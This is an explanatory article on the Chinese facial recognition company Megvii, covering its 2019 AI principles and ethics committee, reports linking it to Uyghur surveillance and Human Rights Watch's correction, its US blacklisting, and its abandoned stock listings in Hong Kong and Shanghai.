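# Megvii's 2019 AI principles and ethics committee, its US blacklisting and its failed stock listings

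## Megvii's business and the surveillance allegations before July 2019

Megvii is a Beijing company that develops facial recognition software. On 8 July 2019 it published six principles for the use of artificial intelligence (AI), and three months later the United States put it on a trade blacklist over surveillance in Xinjiang, a region in far western China. Megvii also applied to list its shares in Hong Kong and later in Shanghai, but neither listing went ahead. In the three months before it published the principles, journalists and the campaign group Human Rights Watch linked Megvii to the surveillance of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people of Xinjiang, and Human Rights Watch then withdrew the most specific of these claims.

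### Face++ and City IoT

Yin Qi, Tang Wenbin and Yang Mu founded Megvii in 2011, after meeting in a class taught by the computer scientist Andrew Yao at Tsinghua University. The company grew out of a face-recognition social app that they had written for fun, according to the South China Morning Post's *Rising Chinese AI star Megvii gets caught in the US-China tech war*. Its best-known product is Face++, a platform that lets developers build face recognition into their own software. More than 300,000 developers used it by October 2018, according to Fortune's *In China, Facial Recognition Tech Is Watching You* (2018). Megvii's customers included phone makers such as Xiaomi and Vivo, and banks, railway stations and airports in China used its technology to check identities.

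Megvii's investors included the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, an investment arm of the Bank of China, and the internet group Alibaba. Ant Financial, an Alibaba affiliate, held about 15% of Megvii and Alibaba held 14%, according to SouthGATV's *Chinese AI unicorn Megvii files for Hong Kong IPO*. The three founders together held only 16.8%, but their shares carried extra votes that gave them a majority of the votes. Fortune had estimated Megvii's value at $2 billion in 2018. A fundraising round in 2019 raised it above $4 billion, as Caixin Global reported in *Risks Mount for Chinese AI Firm as It Heads for IPO* (2019).

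In 2015 Megvii launched City IoT, named after the "internet of things", or networks of connected devices. It combines cameras, sensors and other devices with recognition software for public security and traffic management, and its buyers are largely government bodies. The business brought in about 27% of Megvii's revenue in 2016 and three-quarters in 2018, according to AVCJ's *AI risk watching the watchers*, while the number of cities using it rose from 30 in 2016 to 112 by the middle of 2019. In the first half of 2019 its sales grew by 270% to 694.8 million yuan, the Taipei Times (2019) reported. That was 73% of Megvii's revenue, which implies a total of roughly 950 million yuan for the half-year. Only 4.9% came from outside mainland China, according to The Irish Times' *Megvii Tech eyes Hong Kong IPO valued at $1bn*.

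Megvii openly stated on its website that it served the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police, and that 32 provincial and municipal police bureaus used its "Urban Eyes" security system. The South China Morning Post reported that the ministry had arrested more than 5,000 fugitives with the help of Megvii's technology since 2016. The company also acknowledged receiving more than 200 million yuan in government grants since 2016, according to Caixin Global's *Smart Surveillance Startup Applies for Hong Kong IPO* (2019).

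A company that sells facial recognition to police may not know whose faces they look for. Megvii was often further removed, because it usually sold to system integrators, firms that assemble a complete installation and sell it to the final customer, which could be a government agency. A Megvii representative told the South China Morning Post that the company had no access to the data and simply sold a server loaded with Face++ (*Why one of China's largest facial recognition companies faces a US ban*, 2019). A company that cannot see how its customers use its software did not choose any abuses, but it is also poorly placed to promise that there are none. City IoT made up nearly three-quarters of Megvii's revenue, so the company could not drop government work without fundamentally changing its business.

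### Xinjiang and the April 2019 report

The Chinese government had stepped up repression in Xinjiang since late 2016. Human Rights Watch, in *China's Algorithms of Repression*, described mass arbitrary detention, forced political indoctrination and restrictions on movement and religion, directed at the region's 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. It cited credible estimates that the authorities were holding up to one million people in "political education" camps. Officials had collected DNA samples, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from residents aged 12 to 65, and had set up checkpoints across the region, some with facial recognition. The government presented these measures as counter-terrorism and claimed in March 2019 to have arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014.

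On 14 April 2019 the New York Times published an article by Paul Mozur on facial recognition software that picks out Uyghurs by their appearance and records their movements. According to Hong Kong Free Press' *Authorities using facial recognition tech track Uighur Muslims across China* (2019), police were using it well outside Xinjiang, in wealthy eastern cities such as Hangzhou and Wenzhou, and authorities in one city in central China had checked for Uyghur faces 500,000 times in a month. The article named Megvii, Yitu, SenseTime, CloudWalk and Hikvision as companies that had worked on this technology, according to The China Project's *'Automated racism'* (2019).

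Megvii later told the South China Morning Post that it had not built or adapted its software to single out any ethnic group, and that the software compares individuals with the entries in a database. Matching software of this kind checks whether a face and a stored photograph show the same person, whereas the software that Mozur described sorts strangers by apparent ethnicity without needing to identify them. But Megvii's answer covers only how it designed its software. Police who fill a database with photographs of Uyghur residents can follow those residents with ordinary matching software, even if the code contains no ethnic labels.

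By contrast, Megvii's closest rival, SenseTime, was backing away by mid-April 2019 from a "smart policing" company it had set up with Leon, a large supplier of surveillance technology in Xinjiang. The China Project, drawing on the Financial Times, called this the first time a major Chinese technology company had opted out of operations in the region.

### The police app and the code inside it

The accusation against Megvii became much more specific on 2 May 2019, when Human Rights Watch published its study of the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a police system in Xinjiang that gathers data on residents and flags people for investigation. Officials in the field use a mobile app to send it information and receive instructions. Human Rights Watch had obtained the 20 November 2017 version of the app in early 2018 and engaged Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer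 it.

The app prompts officials to record a person's height, blood type and political affiliation, among other details. It lists 36 types of people for special attention, including people who have returned from abroad, people who seldom use their front door and households that use an unusual amount of electricity. It treats 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. When the central system flags someone, it sends an officer a "mission" to investigate and report back. For people it flags at checkpoints, the source code suggests three possible actions: collecting information, holding the person for interrogation or arresting them immediately.

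Those findings still stand. The claim about Megvii was one entry in the report's list of the app's functions. In the original version, Human Rights Watch stated that the app used Face++ to match people's faces to their identity card photographs and to compare the pictures on two documents. A footnote added that companies had to buy a licence to use Face++ in an app, which suggested a commercial relationship. In its recommendations, Human Rights Watch urged Face++ to make sure that its business did not support the crackdown. It urged the same of Baidu, Hikvision, the state-owned military contractor China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), and the CETC subsidiary that had developed the app.

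Human Rights Watch had no username or password for the app, so it never logged in, and it did not connect to the IJOP's servers. It rebuilt the screens it could and read the source code for the rest. This method can show what code an app contains, but it makes it harder to tell which parts ever run, a limit that turned out to matter.

Megvii had told Human Rights Watch on 1 May, the day before publication, that it had no relationship with the IJOP. A spokesperson told ABC News that the company did not understand why Face++ technology might be in the app, according to Biometric Update's *Megvii accused of providing facial biometrics for repressive Chinese surveillance system*. The same article cited a Bloomberg report that Megvii did have a contract with CETC. It described the Face++ licence as covering uses such as paying bills through government websites and unlocking mobile devices. Megvii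 therefore had a business link to the group that built the IJOP, but nobody had traced that link to the IJOP itself.

### The threat from Washington

Three weeks later, Bloomberg reported that the US government was considering whether to cut several Chinese surveillance companies off from American components and software, as it had done to the telecommunications company Huawei the week before. An early version of the story, which TIME carried as *U.S. Considers Blacklisting Up to Five More Chinese Companies Including Hikvision*, named only the surveillance camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. A fuller version of 23 May, which The Japan Times carried as *U.S. weighs blacklisting Chinese surveillance firms* (2019), added Megvii, Meiya Pico and Iflytek. The reports relied on anonymous sources, who said the reason was the companies' role in helping Beijing repress Uyghurs. The Human Rights Watch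 claim about Face++ still stood at that point and may have counted against Megvii, but the reported concern covered five companies and went well beyond one app.

Yin Qi had given the South China Morning Post an interview about a week before these reports. Asked about Xinjiang, he replied that "technology is definitely not to blame, definitely someone should be responsible", and did not elaborate. In a statement that the newspaper printed in late May, Megvii said it required its clients not to "weaponise" its technology or use it for illegal purposes, including the infringement of human rights. Megvii made this claim after the first reports of a possible blacklisting and about six weeks before it published its principles.

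### What Human Rights Watch took back

By late May, Human Rights Watch had qualified its claim about the app in a note added to its online report, conceding that the original text "did not precisely convey our analysis at that time". It wrote that developers might have left Face++ code in the app without ever deploying it, and that it had not yet reached a conclusion about any relationship between Face++ and the IJOP.

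On 27 May, four days after the fuller Bloomberg story, Megvii wrote again through Brunswick Group, a public relations firm. It said that Face++ code is available to any developer on a public platform and that, according to its own access logs, nobody had ever actively used the Face++ account in the app. Human Rights Watch re-examined the code and published a full correction on 4 June. It found that the Face++ code was in the log-in function, not in the identity checks, and was not connected to any screen police would see. It also agreed that it is not unusual for developers to leave dead code in an app, and on these grounds judged the code inoperable.

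Human Rights Watch established independently that the code had no link to the police screens. The evidence that the account had been idle is Megvii's own reading of logs that only it held. The first finding is enough to refute the original claim, so the exoneration does not depend on trusting Megvii, at least for the version of the app that Cure53 analyzed.

Human Rights Watch therefore withdrew the statement that the app used Face++ to check identities and removed Face++ from the list of companies in its recommendations. It wrote that Face++ "seems not to have collaborated" in the version of the app it had examined, but that the recommendations remained relevant to any company providing public security technology in Xinjiang. It also added a footnote with Megvii's statements about serving the Ministry of Public Security and the 32 police bureaus.

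The correction left several questions open. The corrected report still describes software in the app that matches faces to identity cards, but no longer names a supplier for it. The central IJOP system, which takes in footage from cameras with facial recognition, remained "largely a black box" to Human Rights Watch. The correction did not address who had made the recognition software for those cameras, or settle whether any of Megvii's police customers were in Xinjiang, directly or through an integrator. It also had no bearing on the New York Times report, which concerned different software.

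Some press coverage omitted these limits. Biometric Update reported in *Megvii cleared of supplying biometrics for Chinese surveillance app* that the correction meant Face++ technology was not used in the IJOP, but Human Rights Watch had spoken only of one version of the app. Dai wrote in *AI unicorn Megvii not behind app used for surveillance in Xinjiang* that Human Rights Watch had confirmed that the code was inoperable and never actively used, but the claim that it was never actively used came from Megvii.

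Biometric Update wrote that the correction might weaken the US government's motive for sanctions, but also cited a Financial Times report that Megvii was rethinking its plan to list its shares in 2019. Banks were still preparing the sale, most likely in Hong Kong. The timing had become doubtful because of the threat of sanctions, questions about who Megvii's customers were and how they used its products, and the poor performance of other Chinese technology companies after listing. When Megvii published its principles on 8 July, it had still not filed for the listing, and the US government had not announced a decision on sanctions.

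## What the principles and the ethics committee committed Megvii to

Megvii (2019) published its six principles (the Principles) in a press release that gives each at most three sentences. The company wrote that it had developed them from its own management standards and hoped they would serve as a reference for the whole AI industry. The release describes no committee, complaints procedure or penalty. Megvii described a committee and a whistleblowing procedure seven weeks later, in the draft prospectus it filed with the Hong Kong stock exchange.

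### The six Principles

Integrity is the only principle that Megvii wrote in the first person. The company commits itself to obeying applicable laws and "generally-accepted ethical principles" and to improving the wellbeing of society, and adds that "we do not weaponize our technologies". It does not define "weaponize", so an outsider would struggle to show a breach. If the word covers only arms, such as a drone that aims by face recognition, Megvii could keep the promise while selling surveillance systems to any police force. The word could also cover any use of the software against a group of people. The promise to obey the law is easier to test, but Megvii already had that duty, and Chinese law does little to restrain police surveillance. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a report from MERICS, a Berlin think tank on China, says the country's data protection rules restrict companies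 but leave the government almost free to collect and use citizens' data for policing.

Under the Human Oversight principle, AI should not "trample on human autonomy", and people should be able to oversee its development and decisions and intervene if necessary. Megvii does not specify which people. The person who controls a phone's face unlock is usually the person it scans, but a camera network is controlled by a police operator, whose power to override the system does not protect the autonomy of the people on camera. An outsider would need access to the control room to check compliance.

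Under Technical Robustness and Security, AI products should be accurate, able to withstand attack, extensively tested and rigorously monitored. Megvii does not specify who should do the testing or set a minimum standard. Outsiders can partly check compliance with this principle, because any developer can send photographs to Face++ and count the errors. They cannot do this with a City IoT system that runs on a police bureau's own servers.

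The principle of Fairness and Diversity addresses "developers of AI technologies" in general. They should minimize systematic biases that come from data and algorithms, and their products should be available to everyone regardless of age, gender, race or other characteristics. An outsider could check for bias by comparing Face++'s error rates between groups. But the text covers only unintended bias and access to products, and does not mention products designed to sort people by race, so a classifier that recognized every ethnic group equally well could meet both requirements.

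Under Megvii's accountability principle, AI products should be auditable, and errors, bias and other harm should be promptly acknowledged and corrected once identified. The text does not name an auditor or require anyone to publish the results. An outsider who found a fault could report it, but the release gives contact details only for press queries.

The Data and Privacy Protection principle requires strict protection of "personal information of the end users" and secure storage of the data. The term "end users" covers banking app customers who scan their own faces. But the end user of a City IoT system is the police bureau, so the principle, read literally, leaves out the people who walk past the cameras. It also sets no limit on what a system may collect or how long anyone may keep the data. Outsiders would probably learn of a failure only through a leak.

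Most of the Principles describe what "AI solutions" should be like and do not oblige anyone in particular, because Megvii offered them as a model for the industry. The Chinese version may be more specific. Shang (2019), in *Megvii Publishes "AI Application Criteria", Becoming Industry Rule Maker*, reported that it gives specific operating standards under each of its six headings, along with responses for "every possible situation". But Shang's one example, that AI should develop under human supervision to protect the public from security risks, is no more specific than the English version. On a later web page, *Responsible AI*, Megvii is vaguer still and promises an approach that is "involved, non-confrontational, and action-driven".

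### The European and Chinese models

Megvii could draw on two recent official documents. On 8 April 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which set out seven requirements. On 17 June, a committee under China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued eight national principles, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) gives in English. One of Megvii's executives sat on that seven-member committee, as MERICS notes.

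| Megvii's Principles | EU guidelines | Chinese national principles |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Societal and environmental well-being (in part) | Harmony and friendliness |
| Human Oversight | Human agency and oversight | No heading; "Secure/safe and controllable" comes closest |
| Technical Robustness and Security | Technical robustness and safety | Secure/safe and controllable |
| Fairness and Diversity | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness and justice; Inclusivity and sharing |
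| Accountability | Accountability | Shared responsibility |
| Data and Privacy Protection | Privacy and data governance | Respect privacy |
| No heading | Transparency | No heading; part of "Secure/safe and controllable" |
| No heading | No heading | Open collaboration; Agile governance |

Five of Megvii's six headings closely match European ones, and both lists use the phrase "technical robustness". Megvii credited its own management standards, but the resemblance suggests that whoever drafted the Principles consulted the European list. MERICS found that parts of China's national principles also closely resemble the EU guidelines. Megvii followed Europe on human oversight and went further than Beijing, which called for AI to be "controllable" without specifying that people must be able to intervene.

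Transparency has its own heading only in the EU document. The Chinese committee put it under safety and control, calling for AI systems to become more transparent, explainable and traceable. Under shared responsibility, the committee added a right to know and a duty to give notice of risks. Megvii's English text does not use the word "transparency". Its nearest term is "auditable", but a company can arrange an audit without telling the public anything. Under accountability, the EU guidelines also include redress for people harmed by AI, while Megvii promises only to address the fault. On privacy, Megvii's principles omit the national principles' provisions on the individual's right to know and to choose, limits on collection and use, and ways to revoke permission.

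The most striking omission from Megvii's July principles is human rights. The national principles call for AI to respect human rights and avoid misuse. MERICS warns that "human rights" does not signal liberal democratic values in that text, and that the "societal security" mentioned beside it means stability as the Communist Party defines it, so the national principles were unlikely to protect Uyghurs. But in May Megvii itself had barred clients from weaponizing its technology or using it to infringe human rights. In July the company kept the ban on weaponizing but left out human rights, which it restored in August in a document written for investors.

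### The code, the committee and the covenant

The draft prospectus of 25 August had a separate ethics section containing a code of conduct and the procedures for overseeing it, according to Dai's *China facial recognition unicorn Megvii pledges to guard against weaponisation of AI*. In a letter to investors, Yin Qi wrote, "These are real policies, not mere words," but conceded that "these are early days". IPVM, a research publication on the surveillance industry, posted a copy of the prospectus online, which MERICS later cited.

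Dai counted "eight core principles" in the document, two more than Megvii had published in July. The article names only five, all of which are in the July text: integrity, human oversight, accountability, diversity and privacy protection. *Chinese AI Firm Assures Ethics With Standalone Section in IPO Prospectus*, published by finews.asia, also gives eight, but it looks like a hurried rewrite of Dai's article. It lists the same five principles in the same order, and where Dai wrote that employees could "raise concerns confidentially", it says they could raise concerns "about confidentiality". If so, the count of eight comes from one reporter. Megvii may have added two principles for investors, or Dai may have counted some of the paired headings as two or confused Megvii's principles with the eight national ones. The conflict remains unresolved, but the July release and Shang's account of the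 Chinese version both give six.

Yin Qi chaired the new AI Ethics Committee, which had six members, some from outside the company. It was to review ethical issues in the AI industry and at Megvii, Quartz reported, and to brief the board on its decisions and recommendations. According to MERICS, the recommendations were to draw on internal investigations and whistleblower reports. MERICS counts Megvii among the few Chinese AI companies that had created any internal structure to oversee their principles.

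Yin Qi had a role at both ends of this reporting line. He chaired the committee and ran the company whose sales it was to review, and he and his two co-founders held a majority of shareholder votes. A chief executive who chairs a committee can make it effective, because he can act on its advice immediately. He can also keep a subject off the agenda, and then only the outside members would be well placed to object.

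Employees could report possible improprieties, irresponsible acts or violations to the committee in confidence. This let engineers and sales staff bypass their own managers, but not the chief executive, who chaired the committee.

According to its prospectus, quoted by Quartz, Megvii required customers to covenant that they would not use its technology for "any illegal or inappropriate purposes, including infringement of human rights". It put the same covenant in the terms of use for Face++. The company also wrote that it had structured its products to guard against weaponization and misuse. The quoted passage does not define "inappropriate" or mention inspections or a penalty for breach.

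Whether Megvii could notice a breach depended on the product. It kept access logs for Face++ and had cited them in its dispute with Human Rights Watch, but it said it had no access to data on a customer's own server. The covenant was therefore easiest to police among app developers and hardest in City IoT, the company's largest business.

Megvii warned investors in the draft prospectus that "flaws or misuse of AI technologies", whether by the company or by third parties, could hurt it. It repeated the warning when it applied to list on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. In the prospectus for that listing, *首次公开发行存托凭证并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2021), Megvii said that customers' use of its products might raise ethical problems, which could damage its public image and business. Such warnings are normal in a prospectus, but they show that Megvii regarded its customers'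 conduct as partly its own problem.

### Who sat on the committee, and from when

According to Xinmin Weekly (2020), Yin Qi told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2020 that Megvii had become the first AI company in China to set up an "AI governance committee", in July 2019. The name differs from the one in the prospectus, but he was presumably describing the same body. He said that AI kept coming into conflict with ethics and law, and that a company that failed to remove these "time bombs" in time could face ruin. If his date is right, Megvii formed the committee in the same month as it published the Principles, and after the first reports of a possible blacklisting. The release of 8 July does not mention the committee.

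Megvii's prospectus listed Emmanuel Lagarrigue, chief innovation officer of the French electrical equipment maker Schneider Electric, as a member of its ethics committee. In a statement printed in IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020), Lagarrigue said that he had no relationship with Megvii and had never been part of the committee. He said he had been invited in mid-2019 and had declined later that year, "before that committee was ever assembled".

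In the reply that IPVM published, Megvii wrote that it did not design or customize its products to target or label ethnic groups. The company did not mention Lagarrigue, but that is not an admission, because IPVM did not report whether it had asked Megvii about him.

Lagarrigue did not say when he refused. If it was before 25 August, Megvii named him after he had turned it down. If it was later, Megvii named him without his acceptance and told investors it had set up a committee that, by his account, had not yet come together. A more charitable explanation is that he sounded interested at first and Megvii took that for a yes, but the prospectus would still have been wrong about his membership.

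The two accounts of when the committee began are easier to reconcile. Megvii could have created it on paper in July and convened it months later, which would make both Yin Qi and Lagarrigue right about the timing. They would still disagree about whether Lagarrigue was a member.

Lagarrigue was in a better position than Megvii to know whether he had accepted. But he also had a reason to distance himself from the company, because by the time he spoke to IPVM, the United States had blacklisted Megvii and IPVM was preparing an article about software that recognizes Uyghurs. Megvii had an obvious reason to show investors a senior executive from a well-known European company. The invitation and his reply would settle the matter. MERICS repeats his denial but cites IPVM, so it adds no independent evidence.

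His denial concerns one of six seats, and it does not show that Megvii invented the other members or that the committee never met. But the seat was meant for an outsider, and the committee's independence from its chairman depended on its outside members.

### A police order, step by step

Suppose a police bureau orders a camera system that sorts faces by ethnicity and alerts officers whenever it detects a Uyghur. Several actual Chinese surveillance projects required Uyghur detection, according to MERICS, and IPVM had identified a dozen police departments that used it. IPVM also found a Huawei test report from January 2018, eighteen months before the Principles, recording that Megvii's software passed a test of a "Uyghur alert".

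An employee who wanted Megvii to refuse the order would probably cite Fairness and Diversity, arguing that a system which singles out one ethnic group is biased by design. The sales team could reply that the principle is about unintended bias from data and algorithms, and that this system would do exactly what the customer had asked for. The employee would have a better argument under Integrity, because ethnic profiling by police conflicts with widely accepted ethical principles and, on a broad reading, also counts as weaponizing the technology. MERICS, for example, writes that the Chinese government "weaponizes AI against specific ethnic groups". Megvii could answer that by weaponizing it meant only arms, and that the order was lawful.

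The other Principles would not block the sale. An officer would read each alert and decide what to do, which would satisfy Human Oversight. Technical Robustness would require engineers to make the detection more accurate, which would make it more dangerous to the people it targets. Megvii told IPVM that it does not design products to label ethnic groups. If that were company policy, it would rule out the order, but none of the six Principles contains such a rule.

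The covenant would come next, when the customer signs. That customer might be a system integrator rather than the police. Either way, the promise covers what the customer does with the product, but Megvii itself would have built the offending function. Customers make the promise to Megvii, so Megvii would normally have to enforce it. To do so, it would have to accuse a police bureau of infringing human rights by using a system exactly as Megvii had supplied it.

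The employee could still go to the AI Ethics Committee in confidence. Neither Dai nor Quartz describes a rule that sensitive orders must go to the committee before the company signs, so an order that nobody reports goes through. If somebody reports it, the committee can investigate, and the outside members can argue for refusal in front of the chief executive, who can drop the sale or let it proceed. The committee then briefs the board, which can also stop the sale. None of the published accounts describes the committee itself as having the power to cancel a contract.

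Only Yin Qi or the board could therefore refuse the order, and they could do so with or without the committee. The committee could, however, bring an employee's objection to people from outside the company before the cameras were installed, provided those outside members had in fact joined.

Once the system was running, the Accountability principle would require Megvii to address any harm that came to light. But Megvii would not be able to see the alerts on the bureau's server, so it would depend on the police to report problems with their own operation. The Uyghur residents the system flagged could not use the whistleblowing procedure, which was for employees, and they were not parties to the covenant.

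## The US blacklisting and the failed listings in Hong Kong and Shanghai

On 7 October 2019, three months after Megvii published the Principles and six weeks after it filed the draft prospectus, the US government announced that it was adding the company to the Entity List. Exporters need a licence to send specified US goods and technology to the foreign organisations on this Commerce Department list. Megvii had expected to sell its shares in Hong Kong before the end of the year.

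### How the Entity List works

The End-User Review Committee decides which organisations go on the list. The Commerce Department chairs the committee, which also includes the State, Defense and Energy departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), the official notice of the October decision, the committee adds an organisation by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. A single department can therefore keep a company on the list.

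The committee must have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that an organisation has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. This standard is much lower than the one for proof in a criminal court, and the organisation need not have broken any law. In 2019 human rights were considered only as a matter of foreign policy, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) later amended the criteria to name their protection explicitly.

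A blacklisted company can keep doing business, but it loses most of its American supplies. Exporters need a licence for every item that falls under US export rules, including items already abroad, and they cannot use the usual exemptions. For Megvii and the others blacklisted that day, the Bureau set a "presumption of denial" for licence applications, except in a few categories, such as medical products that protect against chemical or biological agents, where it would consider each application on its merits. The most important loss for an AI company was high-powered computer chips from firms such as Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm, as Gulf Times' *Goldman evaluating role in China's Megvii IPO* pointed out. The order restricts exports but does not prohibit Americans from buying a blacklisted company's shares, so it did not in itself stop Megvii from going public.

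To get off the list, a company sends the committee a written request in English with its reasons. A senior official of the Bureau of Industry and Security replies with the committee's decision.

### The decision of October 2019

The committee added 28 organisations. Twenty were police bodies in Xinjiang: the regional public security bureau, 18 of its local bureaus and a police college. The other eight were the five companies that Bloomberg had named in May (Hikvision, Dahua, Megvii, Meiya Pico and Iflytek) and three more, SenseTime, Yitu and Yixin Science and Technology.

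The Bureau of Industry and Security said all of them had been "implicated in human rights violations and abuses" in China's campaign of repression, mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. It gave the same reason for each. The committee made only one distinction, saying the police were "engaging in" activities contrary to US foreign policy and the companies were "enabling" those activities.

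The notice contains no evidence about Megvii. Megvii's entry gives only its name and two versions of a Beijing address. The entries for Dahua, Hikvision, Meiya Pico and Yixin include addresses in Xinjiang, though an office there proves little. The Bureau wrote that the committee had applied the legal standard to each organisation separately, so the committee presumably held some facts about Megvii. Outsiders cannot tell whether these came from police contracts, press reports or the claim about Face++ that Human Rights Watch had withdrawn in June.

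The notice does not mention company ethics policies. The standard for listing does not call for them either, since it concerns what a company has done and is likely to do. A policy that changed Megvii's conduct could in principle have lowered the risk of future involvement, but no policy adopted in July or August 2019 could undo earlier involvement, which is enough for a listing. The committee also listed SenseTime, which had gone further than publishing principles and had been pulling out of its Xinjiang policing venture since April.

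Megvii said it "strongly objects" to the decision and that there were "no grounds" for it. According to Gulf Times, the company said that around 1% of its revenue came from Xinjiang in 2018 and none in the first half of 2019, and it pointed to the Human Rights Watch correction. The reported statement does not cite the Principles or the AI Ethics Committee.

The revenue figures are the stronger part of this defence, but they also show that Megvii did business in Xinjiang during the crackdown. They do not establish where its software was installed. Megvii usually sold to system integrators, and if it recorded revenue by the integrator's location, a system installed in Xinjiang could count as a sale in Beijing. The correction concerned an app that the Bureau had not mentioned.

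In a letter to staff that October, Yin Qi wrote that Megvii's lawyers were negotiating with the Commerce Department over alternatives to the ban. He thought the department might lift the ban soon, but expected a long technological conflict that made rebuilding the supply chain "unavoidable", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese face recognition firm Megvii denies report it is mulling delay*. He also told staff that Megvii would "firmly carry on" with the listing.

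### The Hong Kong application

When Megvii filed to list in Hong Kong, the city was in its twelfth week of anti-government protests and close to recession, and Alibaba, one of Megvii's main shareholders, had just postponed its own $15 billion listing there. *Chinese A.I. Startup Megvii Files for an IPO in Hong Kong* (Elegant, 2019) reported that Megvii expected to raise between $500 million and $1 billion. Ivan Li, an analyst at CSL Securities, thought this relatively small sum would be easier to raise than the amounts larger companies needed. The exchange usually took about three months to process an application, so a sale seemed likely in the last quarter of 2019.

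Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Citigroup were the joint sponsors, the banks responsible for preparing the application and guiding it through the exchange. The day after the blacklisting, Goldman said it was "evaluating in light of the recent developments". The other two declined to comment. Goldman seems to have stayed, since all three banks were still working on the sale in January, according to The National's *Chinese AI firm Megvii cleared for $500m Hong Kong IPO*.

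In November Bloomberg reported that Megvii was discussing with its advisers whether to delay its share sale until it was off the Entity List. A spokeswoman told the South China Morning Post that the report was untrue. On 21 November the company met the exchange's listing committee, which must approve any share sale. *Chinese AI Giant Megvii Faces HKEX Queries on IPO Application* (Zhong, Fioretti and colleagues, 2019) cited anonymous sources as saying that the exchange still had questions. Some of them arose from public complaints that Megvii had not adequately disclosed the risks of US sanctions.

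An online campaign prompted at least some of the complaints by urging people to write to the listing committee and to the exchange's chief executive, Charles Li. A letter that circulated online accused Megvii of breaching the listing rules. This was an effective argument to choose, since an exchange has to consider whether investors have been properly informed, whatever it thinks of surveillance. Megvii had also filed its draft prospectus before the blacklisting, so it could describe sanctions only as a threat. But a company can fill such a gap with an updated filing, and Zhong and colleagues noted that the exchange had let other share sales proceed after similar questions.

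Megvii then postponed the sale, according to *Blacklisted Chinese AI Startup Megvii Back on Track for HK IPO* (Jia, 2020). On 6 January 2020 Reuters, citing people with direct knowledge of the matter, reported that the exchange had cleared the sale. Megvii was to file updated information and wait until after the Chinese New Year holidays, which began on 25 January. This left it little time to list. The exchange's rules gave it six months from 25 August 2019, after which it could apply for three more, The National reported.

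The application lapsed in February and Megvii did not refile it. Later in 2020, mainland media reported that the company was giving up on Hong Kong. Megvii denied this but said it was discussing a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, according to The Standard's *Megvii denies giving up on HK but eyeing Star*.

### How far the blacklisting was to blame

The blacklisting clearly delayed Megvii's share sale. It raised the questions about sanctions, and the sale slipped from the last quarter of 2019 into the new year. It may also have deterred investors. The expected proceeds were $500 million to $1 billion in August and $500 million in January. But by then the exchange had reportedly cleared the sale and the banks had stayed, so the blacklisting did not make a listing impossible.

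Protests and a weak market are less convincing as the main cause, because both were already present when Megvii decided to file. They may have contributed to the lapse in February, when Covid-19 was also spreading, but they do not explain why Megvii stayed away afterwards. By the time Megvii denied giving up on Hong Kong, small investors there had ordered HK$49 billion worth of shares in NetEase, another Chinese technology company, more than 74 times the amount on offer to them, The Standard reported.

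Megvii's Hong Kong filing also showed an operating loss of more than 115 million yuan for the first half of 2019, according to Biometric Update's *Megvii tries again for major biometrics IPO on Shanghai's Star exchange*. Fu (2020), an analyst at EqualOcean, argued that the company's position in the supply chain kept its margins below what investors had hoped, and that it needed more cash to sustain the business. Such losses could lower the price investors would pay, but they also gave Megvii a strong reason to complete the sale. The exchange knew about them when it reportedly gave its clearance.

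Most likely, the blacklisting caused the delay and made the shares harder to sell, and Megvii then ran out of time in a bad month. It is less clear why Megvii did not try again in Hong Kong, though Shanghai was an obvious alternative.

### The Shanghai application

China launched the STAR Market in 2019 partly to keep its technology companies from listing elsewhere. A company blacklisted by the US government could hope that investors on the STAR Market would be more receptive. Song reported in *After aborted Hong Kong IPO, AI unicorn Megvii shifts to Shanghai's Star* that Megvii prepared its application with the Chinese bank Citic Securities.

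In March 2021 the exchange accepted the application for review. Megvii wanted to raise 6 billion yuan, about $925 million, by issuing just over 253 million shares as depositary receipts, which are certificates that represent shares in a company incorporated abroad. Biometric Update's headline, *Face biometrics giant Megvii approved for $925M IPO on Shanghai Star exchange*, was premature because the exchange had not yet approved the offering.

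Besides warning about ethical risks, the prospectus revealed losses of 14.6 billion yuan between 2018 and mid-2021, according to a July 2026 commentary by the Chinese technology site TMTPost. Sun (2024), in *Megvii Technology CEO Yin Qi Appointed Chairman of Lifan Technology*, reported that Megvii blamed research spending and the accounting treatment of its investors' preferred shares. When a start-up's value rises, accounting rules can treat the resulting increase in the value of such shares as a loss, even though no cash leaves the company. The total therefore overstates how much cash Megvii lost.

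Regulators also asked repeatedly about Megvii's dealings with Ant, which was a shareholder and a customer. Megvii's sales to Ant companies had fallen from 25.7 million yuan in 2018 to 22,200 yuan in 2020.

The exchange approved the listing in September 2021. Megvii still had to register the offering with the China Securities Regulatory Commission, and the application stalled at that stage.

In December 2021 the US Treasury added Megvii and seven other Chinese technology companies to a list that, unlike the Entity List, bars Americans from trading the companies' public securities. The ban had little immediate effect because Megvii had no publicly traded shares, but it would have shut American investors out of a future stock listing.

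Megvii suspended the offering in March 2023. The exchange restarted the registration process that July, after the company updated its financial information, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba-Backed AI Startup Megvii Revives Shanghai IPO Dreams*. Megvii withdrew in November 2024, 38 months after the exchange's approval.

Sun reported that Megvii withdrew because Yin Qi had just become chairman of Lifan Technology, a vehicle maker listed in Shanghai, and the exchange's rules did not allow him to chair both companies. This may explain why Megvii withdrew that month, but not why it had waited three years for registration. Yin Qi had begun buying into Lifan in July 2024, which suggests that he no longer expected the listing to go through soon.

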